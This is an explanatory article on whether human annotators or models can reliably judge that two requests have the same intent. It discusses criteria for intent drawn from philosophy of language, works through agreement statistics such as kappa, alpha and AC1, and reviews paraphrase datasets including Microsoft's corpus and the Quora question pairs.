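# Can People or Models Reliably Judge That Two Requests Have the Same Intent?

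## What "same intent" can mean, and how agreement is measured

A request is a message that asks a person or an AI system for information or action, even if it isn't phrased as a question or command. Its intent is what the requester wants to bring about by sending it. People can express the same intent in very different words, and researchers often use this to test AI systems. They write a new version of a request, called a rewrite, and compare how a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, replies to each version. If the replies differ, they conclude that the model is reacting to wording that shouldn't matter.

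The conclusion holds only if both versions ask for the same thing. A rewrite meant to preserve a request sometimes changes it. This change is called drift, and it can make a sound model look erratic. The researchers, annotators (people who label examples for a study) or another language model therefore have to judge whether each pair has the same intent. How far to trust those judgments depends on what exactly the judges are comparing and how often they agree.

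### One pair of requests, four criteria

Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, imagine a frustrated traveller at an airport. "Is there any way to get to Terminal B faster?" and "How do I get to the gate for flight 718?" express the same intent in their view, because either way the traveller wants the fastest path to the destination. A slightly simpler pair shows how much hangs on the word "same":

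- "How do I get to Terminal B?"
- "Where does flight 718 leave from?"

Suppose flight 718 leaves from Terminal B, and the person asking has a ticket for it and is standing in the departures hall.

One criterion is literal meaning. Two statements have the same literal meaning if each entails the other, so that neither could be true while the other was false. Questions are neither true nor false, but the criterion naturally extends to them if we say that two questions mean the same when a full answer to either would settle the other, whatever the facts. The airport pair fails this test because, if the airline moved the flight to Terminal A, perfect directions to Terminal B would not settle where the flight was.

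A looser criterion is that the two requests have the same acceptable answers in the situation at hand. The pair still fails. "Terminal B, gate 14" fully answers the flight question but doesn't help someone who already knows the terminal and wants directions. "Take the shuttle from level 2" helps that person but doesn't answer the flight question. One long reply could answer both, which is perhaps why pairs like this look equivalent to people used to clerks who offer more information than they were asked for.

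Or one can compare what each requester wants the hearer to do. A clerk who sees the suitcase would probably take the flight question as a request for directions and point down the hall in either case, so the two requests are the same in this sense. But if a father phones the day before to find out where to drop off his son, he wants only the name of a terminal, so the requests are different.

The last criterion is further purpose, which is the reason the requester wants the answer or action. Our ticket-holder wants to catch the plane, whichever question they ask. Someone who asks the way to Terminal B to get to their shift at the coffee counter there has a different purpose.

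It would be easy to read these criteria as a ladder from strict to loose, with each rung implying the next. They aren't. Put the original pair beside a case in which two people use identical words:

| Criterion | The ticket-holder asks the terminal question, then the flight question | The ticket-holder and the coffee seller both ask the terminal question |
|---|---|---|
| Literal meaning | different | same |
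| Acceptable answers | different | same |
| Action wanted | same | same |
| Further purpose | same | different |

If a study reports "same intent" without naming its criterion, the phrase could therefore mean nearly opposite things. Even a careful paper can switch between criteria. Kunievsky and Evans judge intent by purpose in their airport example, but their formal account defines it as what the user wants the model to say. Under that definition, a prompt about a fair coin (answer 1 for heads, 0 for tails) has the same intent as a prompt about a random number (answer 1 if positive, 0 if negative), because each should produce 1 and 0 equally often. Few people would say the two prompts have the same purpose. For practical testing, they use an evaluator who sorts prompts by intent, but they don't specify the evaluator's criterion.

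### What a speaker means, does and is after

Philosophers of language and action drew these distinctions long before anyone needed them for software. Paul Grice distinguished what a sentence means in general from what a speaker means by it on a particular occasion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, he thought speaker's meaning was entirely a matter of what the speaker intends.

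*Meaning* (Grice, 1957) proposes that to mean something by an utterance is to intend it to produce some effect in an audience by means of the audience's recognition of that intention. Grice imagines wanting a greedy man to leave the room. If Grice throws a pound note out of the window, the throw doesn't mean anything, because the man will go after the money whether or not he recognizes the plan. Pointing at the door does mean something, because it works by getting the man to recognize that Grice wants him to leave.

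A request is built so that its hearer will recognise the intention behind it, which should make judging requests somewhat easier. But Grice held that only the speaker's "primary intention" belongs to the meaning. If a speaker gives a man some information in the hope that he will then do something, the hoped-for action is not part of what the utterance meant. The ticket-holder needs the clerk to recognise that she wants directions, but not that she wants to catch a plane, and she may not care whether he does. Judges will probably be better at identifying the action wanted, which the requester is trying to display, than the further purpose, which the requester may leave out or hide.

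Grice also said that hearers settle doubtful cases by presuming that a speaker means what people normally mean by the words. If that leaves two readings, they use the context. For example, they assume that a man who calls for a "pump" at a fire doesn't want a bicycle pump. An annotator who sees only two sentences on a screen doesn't have that kind of context.

In *How To Do Things with Words*, J. L. Austin distinguishes three acts that someone who says "Shoot her!" may perform. They are the locutionary act (saying those words with that sense, about that woman), the illocutionary act (urging, advising or ordering the hearer to shoot) and the perlocutionary act (persuading the hearer to shoot, or getting him to do it). The same words can be used for different illocutionary acts. In an example from Harris and McKinney's *Speech-Act Theory*, a speaker can use "You can't park your car there" to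 describe the local bylaws or to issue a command.

John Searle developed Austin's scheme. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* explains that Searle and Daniel Vanderveken characterised each kind of speech act by seven features, including its point and the strength of that point. Requesting and insisting have the same point, to get the hearer to do something, but insisting is stronger. So a rewrite that turns a polite question into a demand seeks the same action but changes the speech act. Searle also gave an account of indirect speech acts, in which a speaker performs one act by performing another. For example, "Can you pass the salt?" is normally an indirect request, meaning that it asks for the salt without literally saying so.

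Austin's three acts match the criteria only roughly. The locutionary act corresponds to literal meaning and the illocutionary act to the action wanted. But a perlocutionary act is an effect of speaking, typically on the hearer, and a further purpose can lie well beyond that. For example, a traveler may make a request to a clerk in order to board a plane, and boarding is not an effect on the clerk.

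Elizabeth Anscombe is the better guide to purposes. In *Intention* (1957), she considers a man who moves his arm to work a pump, to fill a house's water supply, to poison the people inside. Each time he is asked "Why?", his answer gives a new description of what he is doing. Anscombe concludes that these descriptions form an order, in which each one states an intention in the action as the previous one describes it. All of them can be right. An action can also be intentional under one description but not under another. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Oedipus, who intentionally struck a man and, with the same blow, unintentionally struck his father.

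The ticket-holder's question has such an order too. She is asking about a flight in order to find the gate, to catch the plane, to be at her sister's wedding. Another traveller may also be asking in order to find the gate, but have no wedding to attend. Far enough along the order, almost any two requests share a purpose, because nearly everyone wants their life to go well. Unless the instructions say where along the order to stop, each judge will pick their own stopping point, and two judges can't be expected to apply "same further purpose" in the same way.

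### Observed agreement, kappa and alpha

Say that the instructions do fix a criterion, and that two judges, A and B, independently label 100 pairs of requests "same" or "different". These counts are invented:

| | B: same | B: different | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: same | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| A: different | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The judges give the same label to 45 + 35 = 80 pairs, so observed agreement is 0.80. That sounds respectable, but two people who never read the requests and tossed coins instead would agree on about half of them. In a survey from 2008 that remains a good guide to the statistics, Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, explain the usual correction. Work out the agreement that chance alone would produce, and then ask what share of the remaining room the judges filled. With Ao for observed and Ae for expected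 agreement, the formula is:

κ = (Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae)

Cohen's kappa, the version for two judges, estimates chance agreement from how often each judge uses each label. A says "same" 60% of the time and B 50%. If their labels were unrelated, both would choose "same" on 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30 of the pairs and "different" on 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20, so expected agreement is 0.50. Observed agreement is 0.80, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and negative values mean less agreement than chance.

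Fleiss's kappa measures agreement among more than two judges by comparing their judgments in pairs. If two judges say "same" and a third says "different", one of the three pairs agrees, so the item scores 0.33. Fleiss's kappa estimates chance agreement from all the judges' pooled labels.

Krippendorff's alpha also pools the labels, but its formula uses disagreement, with Do observed and De expected:

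α = 1 − Do / De

In the invented table, the judges disagree on 20% of the pairs. Their 200 labels include 110 of "same" and 90 of "different", so the probability that two labels drawn at random differ is 2 × 110 × 90 / (200 × 199), about 0.497. Alpha is 1 − 0.20 / 0.497, or 0.60 again. The two statistics are usually close on simple data like this. Alpha is more useful when there are many judges and some of them skipped items, or when the labels are grades. On a five-point similarity scale, for example, the researcher can use squared distances, so that a 4 against a 5 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16. Artstein and Poesio warn that a different choice of distance gives a different alpha for the same labels.

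### When nearly every pair is "same"

Checks on rewrites seldom produce such a balanced table. The rewriter was trying to preserve the request, so most pairs should come out "same". Here is a second invented table, for a rewriter who mostly succeeded:

| | B: same | B: different | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: same | 88 | 5 | 93 |
| A: different | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 93 | 7 | 100 |

Observed agreement has risen by ten percentage points to 0.90, but kappa has fallen by more than half. Two judges who each say "same" 93% of the time would agree by chance on 0.93 × 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.8698 of the pairs, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.8698) / (1 − 0.8698) = 0.23. Alpha is 0.24.

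Artstein and Poesio think the low value is deserved, though statisticians often call this result a paradox. Their algebra shows why. When one label is rare and both judges use it equally often, kappa is close to the share of one judge's rare labels that the other judge also gave. Judge A called seven pairs "different", and B agreed on two of them. Two sevenths is 0.29, and subtracting a small correction (5/93) gives a kappa of 0.23. Judges who label almost everything "same" will agree most of the time even if neither can recognise drift.

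Kilem Gwet disagreed and blamed the way kappa estimates chance agreement. Gwet's AC1 uses the same outer formula as kappa but calculates expected agreement differently. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives the calculation, in which each label's overall share is multiplied by one minus that share, and the sum of these products is divided by the number of labels minus one. With two labels this is 2p(1 − p), where p is the overall share of "same", and it cannot exceed 0.5. In the balanced table p is 0.55, expected agreement is 0.495 and AC1 is 0.60, the same as kappa to two decimals. In the lopsided table p is 0.93, expected agreement drops to 0.1302, and AC1 is 0.89.

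Gaps of that size also occur in real data. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, compared two filters that a technology company was considering for a chatbot feature. Each filter labelled the same 7,795 questions as controversial or not. The filters agreed on 6,784 questions, passing 6,720 and flagging 64, so observed agreement was 87%. Kappa was 0.094, while the formula for AC1 would give 0.85. One filter flagged 87 questions and the other 1,052, a difference that readers could not have seen from the 87% agreement or an AC1 of 0.85 alone.

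For checks on rewrites, kappa's severity seems mostly right, because the purpose of checking is to find the rare bad rewrite. AC1 is useful when drift is rare, because a few disputed pairs can then change kappa sharply, and a low kappa may reflect the scarcity of "different" pairs more than careless judging. But a high AC1 is not evidence that the judges can detect drift. The safest practice is to publish the full table, as Artstein and Poesio recommend, so that readers can see how the judges used the rare label.

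### Agreement and being right

All these statistics measure reliability, which is whether judges agree with each other. They don't measure validity, which here is whether the judges are right about what the requester meant. Poor reliability undermines validity, since judges who contradict each other can't all be right. But good reliability doesn't establish validity, because, as Artstein and Poesio point out, two observers of an event may share a prejudice and both be wrong.

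Kraus and Kroll retell a case in which a team at the University of California, Los Angeles sorted television programmes into categories of violence. The team worked hard to get its coders to agree and succeeded, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Detailed rules had made the coding more consistent but less faithful to what the team wanted to measure.

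Same-intent labels are open to a similar failure. Annotators who lack context will assume, as Grice's hearers do, that the requester meant what people normally mean by the words. If they all make the same assumption, their agreement will be high even when the requester meant something unusual. A majority vote then turns their shared guess into a reference label, the label that a dataset treats as correct, and the mistake will not show up in the agreement figures.

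The obvious remedy is to ask the requester. This works well where it is possible, and researchers could probably do it more, but it isn't perfect. Grice noticed that a speaker who has to explain a very unclear remark may be deciding how to take the words more than remembering what they meant. Anscombe asks whether people can determine their intentions just by saying what they are, and illustrates the difficulty with a man who pumps water he knows is poisoned and says he was only doing his job.

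Some pairs may also have no correct label. Kraus and Kroll separate tasks that written guidelines can define well from tasks in which people must draw on their own experience and beliefs. In the second kind, they argue, disagreement is information about the judges, and researchers should keep it instead of removing it by majority vote. Guidelines can probably define how to judge literal meaning, but people seem much more likely to draw on their own experience and beliefs when they judge why a stranger wants to know how to open a lock.

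### How much agreement is enough

The best-known scale for kappa comes from Landis and Koch, who wrote for medical researchers in 1977. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* lists their bands: poor at zero or below, slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80, and almost perfect above that. Landis and Koch admitted that the divisions were arbitrary. They did not base them on how much harm a given amount of disagreement does to a study, and probably could not have, since that differs between studies. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that AC1 values aren't comparable with kappa's, so the bands don't apply to AC1, and an AC1 of 0.89 can't be called "almost perfect" on this scale.

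Content analysts, who draw conclusions from coded texts, are stricter. Klaus Krippendorff at first suggested 0.8 for good reliability and 0.67 as the minimum for tentative conclusions, and later called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard". The kappa of 0.60 in the balanced table above is "moderate" agreement by Landis and Koch's standard but too low for even tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's. The estimate is also imprecise. With 100 pairs, Cohen's approximate standard error is 0.08, which gives a plausible range of about 0.44 to 0.76.

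Artstein and Poesio call choosing an adequate level of agreement "little more than a black art". In their own work, only values above 0.8 ensured labels of reasonable quality, but they acknowledge that other researchers have built useful collections at around 0.7, and they doubt that one threshold suits every purpose. For same-intent judgments, 0.8 seems a sensible minimum when a single label decides something, such as whether a rewrite stays in a test or whether a model has broken a rule. Between 0.67 and 0.8, averages over many pairs may still be informative, provided the errors aren't all in the same direction. Agreement that is merely better than chance is very weak evidence that the labels are reliable.

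These thresholds apply only if the judges worked separately. According to Artstein and Poesio's summary, Krippendorff requires at least three judges who are chosen by stated criteria, follow written instructions fixed in advance, and don't confer. Judges who discuss the hard pairs before labelling them will agree more, but their agreement will no longer show whether others could reproduce the labels.

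## News sentences: the Microsoft paraphrase corpus and its successors

The best-known collection of human judgments about whether two sentences mean the same thing is Microsoft's, from 2005. It contains pairs of sentences from news stories, each labeled as paraphrases or not. Two sentences count as paraphrases if judges accept that they mean the same thing under the collection's criterion. Because the sentences are statements, the judges compare meanings and don't have to work out what anyone wants or why, which should make their task easier than judging the intent of requests.

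### How the corpus came together

Two news sentences picked at random almost never mean the same thing, so most of the work went into finding candidate pairs. Dolan and Brockett (2005), in *Automatically Constructing a Corpus of Sentential Paraphrases*, started with online news stories grouped by topic into 32,408 clusters. They used rules of thumb about wording, length and position in the article to extract about 13 million sentence pairs. They cut these to 49,375, partly by keeping only articles whose authors they could identify. They also required the two sentences to share at least three words but differ by at least eight insertions or deletions, which removed pairs that differed only in spelling or light editing.

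A classifier, a program that learns from human-labelled examples how to sort new ones, then picked out likely paraphrases. Dolan and Brockett set it to accept too many pairs because they wanted "near-miss" pairs as well as real paraphrases. It accepted 20,574 pairs, from which they drew 5,801 at random. Two judges independently decided whether each pair was "semantically equivalent", and a third settled disagreements. The judges labelled 3,900 pairs, or 67%, "equivalent".

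The judges agreed on 84% of the pairs on average, with a kappa of 0.62. These figures are roughly consistent. If two judges each accept 67% of the pairs, chance agreement is 0.67 × 0.67 + 0.33 × 0.33 = 0.56, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 0.64. The 67% is the rate after tie-breaking, and if both judges had accepted 70%, kappa would be 0.62.

The first two judges must have disagreed on about 930 pairs, leaving the third judge to decide those labels. If the first two were equally ready to accept pairs, each rejected 33 in every 100 and both rejected the same 25, so when one saw a difference that mattered, the other did too about three times in four. Dolan and Brockett were surprised that agreement was so high on such an ill-defined task. Corrected for chance, it is still below the 0.67 that Krippendorff wanted for even tentative conclusions.

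### Why they settled for "mostly" the same

Dolan and Brockett decided against requiring each sentence to entail the other, the test for literal meaning described earlier, because it would have left them with pairs of almost identical strings. News agencies republish each other's copy with small edits, so the raw data were full of sentences in which "however" had become "but". Such pairs are useful for finding synonyms, but Dolan and Brockett wanted examples of people saying the same thing in substantially different ways, and these nearly always differed somewhat in content. They therefore told the judges to use their best judgment about whether the sentences, at a high level, "mean the same thing".

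Both judges accepted a pair in which one sentence reads "Charles O. Prince, 53, was named as Mr. Weill's successor." The other reports the same appointment but adds that Prince had long been Weill's confidant. The longer sentence entails the shorter one, but not the reverse. Most of the accepted pairs have a mismatch like this, and some mismatches are larger. Two reports of David Gest's lawsuit against Liza Minnelli both say he accused her of beating him while drunk, but only one says he accused her of throwing a lamp.

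A newspaper reader can probably ignore the extra detail, but it may matter a great deal in a request. For example, someone who asks for help with a speech about Charles Prince should get a different speech if they add that he is their longtime confidant. So labels that treat the two news sentences as equivalent are a poor guide to whether two requests have the same acceptable answers.

The labels are also loose because the judges did not see the original sentences. Dolan and Brockett first replaced several classes of names and figures with generic tags, so that "Tuesday" appeared only as a day and "$10,000" only as a sum of money. They restored the original words in the released corpus. Two sentences with different days or sums could therefore be labeled "equivalent" because the judges could not see the difference. Judges comparing requests to book a flight or pay a bill would need to see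 those details.

### When more concrete instructions lowered agreement

Dolan and Brockett tried to make the task more concrete, but this mostly reduced agreement. When they gave the judges a checkbox for cases in which one sentence fully entailed the other, the judges became frustrated, worked more slowly and agreed less. They also tried to list grammatical differences that shouldn't count against a pair, which in most cases led to what they call a "collapse" in agreement. They don't give figures, so the size of these effects is unclear.

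Their explanation is that each pair is so idiosyncratic that common sense has to take precedence over formal guidelines. This is probably part of the reason, but one firm rule did help. The judges had to treat a pronoun or short description as equivalent to the full name it stood for, so that "the company" counted as the same as "SCC". A judge can apply this rule without deciding how much the difference matters. A list of harmless grammatical changes is harder to use, because the judge has to recognise the change, decide whether it's on the list, and then decide whether the rest of the sentence means the same.

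The checkbox may instead have failed because entailment is a separate and slightly harder question. *Paraphrasing, Textual Entailment, and Semantic Similarity Above Word Level* (Kovatchev, 2022) describes an experiment in which ten crowd workers (people recruited online for small paid tasks) judged each of 520 sentence pairs, with separate tasks for paraphrase and entailment. When asked whether the sentences had approximately the same meaning, the workers agreed 87% of the time, and their average kappa with the majority vote was 0.67. When asked whether the first sentence made the second true, the figures were 83% and 0.61. Only 64% of the pairs that the majority called paraphrases also counted as entailments in both directions. In one pair, girls around the world have a higher chance of a good education in the first sentence and get one in the second. The workers mostly accepted these as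 paraphrases, although neither follows from the other. Microsoft's judges had to keep both standards in mind at once, and each may well have let one affect the other in their own way.

Narrow questions can still work well. In *Towards Human Understanding of Paraphrase Types in Large Language Models* (2024), two annotators checked whether a model had correctly applied a given type of paraphrase, and their Fleiss's kappa was 0.80. They had one identifiable change to look for. For checks on rewritten requests, replacing part of the overall question with narrow ones (did a date change? did a condition disappear?) may work better than adding rules to it.

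The loose instructions may also have produced agreement for a bad reason. Judges who only ask whether two sentences feel the same may overlook the same differences. If a rule makes them notice those differences, they will disagree about how much each one matters, and agreement will fall even though the judgments are more careful. Dolan and Brockett's results can't rule this out, since there was no independent standard for the correct labels.

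### Three kappas that measure different things

Later teams changed almost every part of this design, and the numbers they report look more alike than they are.

Kanerva, Ginter and colleagues (2021), in *Finnish Paraphrase Corpus*, gave their annotators the most detailed instructions, with a 17-page manual and daily meetings to discuss difficult cases. The annotators mostly picked candidate pairs by hand from alternative Finnish subtitles for the same film or television episode, and 98% of the 53,572 pairs are paraphrases at least in their context. They then graded each pair from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (interchangeable in any reasonable context). They could add flags to a 4 if the sentences differed in level of detail, in style, or in some minor way such as "this" for "that".

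On the 1,175 examples that at least two people labelled independently, kappa between annotators was 0.41. Kappa between each annotator and the final label was 0.62, the same as Microsoft's, but the team settled that label in a meeting after seeing the individual answers. If chance agreement was similar in both comparisons, the published figures imply that two annotators gave the same full label only about half the time. Some of the gap between 0.41 and Microsoft's 0.62 surely comes from having many possible labels instead of two, and so few obvious non-paraphrases. When Kanerva and colleagues ignored the flags for style and minor deviations, kappa between annotators rose only to 0.45.

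All the annotators also helped to revise and extend the annotation manual regularly during the work, according to *Annotation Guidelines for the Turku Paraphrase Corpus* (2021), which covers the corpus as it grew past 100,000 pairs. That's a sensible way to get good labels, but outsiders with only the manual would probably agree less.

In *PARADE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested whether expertise helps people judge paraphrases. They collected definitions of computer science terms from students' online flashcards and paired up definitions of the same term. "Binary instructions used by the cpu" and "the lowest level of code made up of 0s and 1s" both define machine code, but a reader needs to know some computing to see it. Forty computer science students labelled the 10,182 pairs, with three students labelling each pair, and their agreement with the majority label averaged a kappa of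 0.65. Three students from other subjects matched only 62% of the labels on a sample of these pairs, compared with 70% on a sample of Microsoft's pairs, so knowledge of the subject matters.

The 0.65, however, greatly overstates how well the annotators agreed with each other, because each annotator's own vote is part of the majority. Three people who labeled pairs by tossing coins would each match the majority 75% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.5. More generally, if three annotators use two labels equally often, the kappa between any two of them is twice their kappa against the majority, minus one. For 0.65, that gives 0.30. This conversion is rough because the students used a four-point scale that He and colleagues then reduced to two labels, but the experts may well have agreed with each other less than Microsoft's judges did.

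Comparing a person with a majority vote is fairer when that person isn't one of the voters. *A Continuously Growing Dataset of Sentential Paraphrases* (2017) collected pairs of tweets that share a link, and an expert independently labelled 300 of the pairs. Kappa between the expert and the majority of six crowd workers was 0.739, one of the better results for paraphrase. This suggests that the majority of six ordinary readers can come fairly close to an expert when the subject needs no special training, though a single reader might not. If the expert's labels are correct, the majority also missed about a fifth of the real paraphrases.

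Evidence of this kind is scarce. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, also had both crowd participants (50 degree-holders) and experts (five researchers on plagiarism detection) rate machine-paraphrased passages. But they rated clarity, fluency and coherence, so their agreement wouldn't tell us whether the two groups see the same meaning.

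Some of the disagreement may come from using one definition for too many purposes. Dou, Jiang and Xu (2022), in *Improving Large-scale Paraphrase Acquisition and Generation*, argue that recognising paraphrases and generating them need separate definitions, and they labelled their 130,000 pairs of tweets accordingly. Requests probably need separate definitions too, because a pair that is close enough for grouping similar questions may not be close enough for testing whether a model answers them consistently.

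### Twenty readers and a news interview

With two or three judges per pair, it's hard to tell a careless label from a pair that reasonable people read differently. Wegmann, van den Broek and Nguyen (2024), in *What's Mine becomes Yours*, therefore collected many more labels, 5,581 for 600 exchanges from American news interviews. Annotators decided whether the host had paraphrased any part of what the guest had just said, and if so highlighted the words in both turns. A paraphrase had to mean approximately the same thing in that situation, which is closer to what people do with requests than comparing sentences out of context.

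Wegmann and colleagues wanted something between Microsoft's brief instructions and the long Finnish manual, so they built a 15-minute training in which annotators had to get each example right before moving on. Only 49% of those who finished it passed. Even so, agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.19 to 0.32, depending on the set of exchanges.

One guest says that maybe the money will help, and the host replies, "It can't hurt, let's put it that way." Nine of 20 annotators called this a paraphrase. The host might be agreeing or politely doubting that the money will help, and closer reading won't settle which. Wegmann and colleagues checked 100 annotations by hand and found 90 at least plausible, so they attributed most of the disagreement to the exchanges themselves. They were checking their own data and may have been generous about what is plausible. But people had also been more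 divided on the exchanges that GPT-4 got wrong, which fits their explanation.

People agreed more about where a paraphrase was. Alpha for the highlighted words was between 0.42 and 0.53, and on average two annotators' highlights shared at least half their words. These figures cover only exchanges in which at least two annotators found a paraphrase, and they leave out the annotators who found none. Still, annotators often seem to have noticed the same two phrases but disagreed about whether they were close enough to count as a paraphrase. If the same is true of rewritten requests, asking judges to mark what changed would be worthwhile even when they can't agree on whether the change matters.

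### What the choice of pairs does to agreement

These figures all depend on which pairs the judges saw. Microsoft's judges saw few pairs that were easy to reject. Kovatchev and two colleagues later had linguists examine the 1,901 rejected pairs, and the linguists found only 260 that were substantially different throughout. The rest differed in a few elements, most often because one sentence included something the other left out. In one such pair, the Canadian dollar "continued to slip" in one sentence and "was on the rise again" in the other.

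*PARAPHRASUS* (Michail, Clematide and Opitz, 2024) used only pairs that earlier raters had scored between 4 and 5 on a scale where 5 means completely equivalent. An expert in semantics and a student labelled 338 of them and disagreed on 56, for a kappa of 0.63, almost the same as the Microsoft corpus's. After discussion they still couldn't agree on 13, and labelled those "not a paraphrase" because it is easier to argue for a difference than against one. By contrast, Kovatchev's crowd workers matched the expert labels 98% of the time on ten hand-picked control pairs, while agreement on the main set was 87%.

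Easy pairs can greatly inflate agreement scores. Suppose we add 5,801 unrelated pairs to Microsoft's 5,801, and both judges reject every new one. Observed agreement rises from 84% to 92%. The share of "equivalent" labels halves to about 34%, which leaves chance agreement almost unchanged, so kappa rises from 0.64 to 0.82. That takes it from below Krippendorff's minimum to above his standard for good reliability, even though the judges are no better at recognizing pairs that are close but not equivalent.

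Real judges aren't quite so reliable on unrelated pairs, and then the chance-corrected figure can go the other way. Wegmann and colleagues selected their three sets of interview exchanges differently:

| Set | Exchanges with a paraphrase, by majority | Average match with the other annotators' majority | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 54 of 100 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Random | 13 of 100 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
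| Mostly paraphrases | 254 of 400 | 0.65 | 0.19 |

The set with the most difficult paraphrases scored worst on both measures, as expected. The random set had more unrelated exchanges and should have been easier, but its average match was barely higher than the balanced set's, and its alpha was lower. The likely reason is that it had few real paraphrases, which lowers alpha, as in the lopsided table earlier. Wegmann and colleagues also collected extra labels on contested exchanges in the random and mostly-paraphrase sets, which probably lowered the figures for both sets further.

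Rewritten requests are nearly always close to their originals, so two judges will probably agree on them about as often as they do on near-miss pairs. On this evidence, that means agreement of around 0.6 at best, and quite possibly lower. A team that mixes in unrelated requests to check judges' attention should leave them out when calculating agreement.

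## Quora questions: same-intent labels that people could not reproduce

The question pairs Quora released in 2017 are real requests for information, unlike the statements Microsoft's judges compared. Their labels are meant to record whether both questions have the same intent. When researchers tested people against these labels in 2019, the people did worse than a language model.

### One page for each question

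Quora, a question-and-answer site, wanted a single page for each distinct question, so that readers could find all the answers in one place and writers could reach everyone who was interested. Its announcement of the dataset, reproduced in Baselight's *First Quora Dataset Release*, says that "Which state in the United States has the most people?" and "What is the most populous state in the USA?" should share a page because "the intent behind both is identical". Slides from a talk by Quora (2017) give the goal as "Single canonical question per intent".

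Intent here seems to mean the answer the asker wants. Two questions belong on one page if the same answers would serve both sets of readers, whatever either asker plans to do with the information. But Quora also described duplicates as "semantically equivalent", which sounds more like literal meaning. The two standards give the same result for the questions about the most populous state, but different results for many of the other pairs.

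The public data contain 404,290 labelled pairs. *Natural Language Understanding with the Quora Question Pairs Dataset* (Sharma, Graesser and colleagues, 2019) reports 149,263 duplicates, or 37%. Quora's original sampling method had produced far more duplicates than non-duplicates, so the company added non-duplicates, including pairs of "related questions", which concern similar topics but ask different things. Quora warned that the mixture did not represent the questions people ask on the site.

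Kaggle, a site for data-science contests, then ran a competition to predict the labels. According to InData Labs, the organisers believed that the labels were a reasonable consensus on the whole, but warned that this "may often not be true" of individual pairs. *Quora Question Pair Analysis*, a notebook on the code-sharing site GitHub, repeats a fuller version of the warning, according to which human experts supplied the labels but "reasonable people will disagree". Neither the warning nor Quora's announcement includes the experts' instructions or how often they agreed.

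### Five people and a model

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine language tests for models, including the Quora pairs and the Microsoft corpus. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) measured how well people do on the same tests. For each dataset, Nangia and Bowman drew 500 random test pairs and had five crowd workers label each one. The workers first read short instructions and practised on 20 examples, where they could click to see the official answers. The majority vote counted as the human answer.

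Nangia and Bowman compared these answers with those of BERT, a language model from 2018 that had received further training, called fine-tuning, on 364,000 labelled Quora pairs. They reported two scores. Accuracy is the share of pairs on which the answer matches the official label. F1 combines precision (the share of pairs judged duplicates that have that label) with recall (the share of labelled duplicates that the judge found):

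F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Researchers usually multiply F1 by 100. Pairs correctly judged "different" don't count towards F1, so a judge can't earn a high score just by always answering "different" when most pairs are different.

| | Quora: accuracy | Quora: F1 | Microsoft: accuracy | Microsoft: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, majority of five | 80.4% | 59.5 | 80.8% | 86.3 |
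| BERT | 89.3% | 72.1 | 85.4% | 89.3 |
| People, where all five agreed | 89.4% | 74.1 | 90.2% | 93.6 |
| BERT, on those same pairs | 92.5% | 78.0 | 88.9% | 92.7 |

BERT's scores come from the full test sets and the workers' from only a sample, but the standard error on 500 pairs is about two percentage points, much smaller than the nine-point gap on Quora.

People's F1 score is much lower on Quora than on the Microsoft corpus, mostly because the two datasets have different mixes of pairs. About two thirds of Microsoft's pairs are paraphrases, so a judge who called every pair a paraphrase would have an F1 of about 80. Kappa gives a fairer comparison, and we can calculate it from the published scores. On Quora, the workers matched 402 of 500 labels, and an F1 of 59.5 is possible only if 72 of those matches were duplicates and 330 were not. Kappa between the workers' majority vote and Quora's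 labels is therefore between 0.47 and 0.49, depending on how the other 98 pairs divide between missed duplicates and false ones. The same calculation gives 0.54 to 0.56 for people on the Microsoft corpus, and about 0.66 for BERT on both.

The scores also suggest that the workers weren't simply stricter than Quora. BERT's results are possible only if at most a quarter of the Quora test pairs were duplicates, a smaller share than in the public data. If that also holds for the 500 sampled pairs, at least about half of the 98 mismatches were pairs that the workers marked as duplicates and Quora had labeled as different.

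### Could anyone have guessed the rule?

Nangia and Bowman had no access to the material that Quora's labellers used, so they tried to infer the labelling rule from the data. They found it difficult to write concise instructions that matched the labels.

Quora labels "If Trump were elected, would he pardon Edward Snowden?" and "What is Trump's take on Edward Snowden?" as duplicates, though their literal meanings and acceptable answers differ. "No" answers the first question but is a poor answer to the second, while a summary of Trump's remarks about Snowden answers the second but doesn't settle the first. Someone who runs a question site might still reasonably merge them, since most readers of either page would be glad to find both kinds of answer, but usefulness to readers is a looser standard than identical intent.

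But if that's the rule, it's hard to see why "What do Russian people think of Gorbachev?" is not a duplicate of "What is the perception of Mikhail Gorbachev among Russians today?" A strict judge could point to the word "today", but would then have to reject the Snowden pair too.

Labels are also inconsistent when an added condition makes one question narrower than the other. Among 25 random pairs that Nangia and Bowman reprint, a question about the best affordable resorts in Goa is labeled a duplicate of one about affordable and safe *beach* resorts there. A question about countries that offer free education to Indian students is labeled as different from one about *European* countries with mostly free university education. A worker who saw the first pair in training would have good reason to mislabel the second as a duplicate.

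Some labels are probably mistakes. "How do people join ISIS?" and "Why do people join ISIS?" are labeled duplicates, although the first is about the process and the second is about motives. An AI system should not treat them alike. Sharma and colleagues also found the opposite mistake, with "What bird is this?" and "What is this bird?" labeled "not duplicate".

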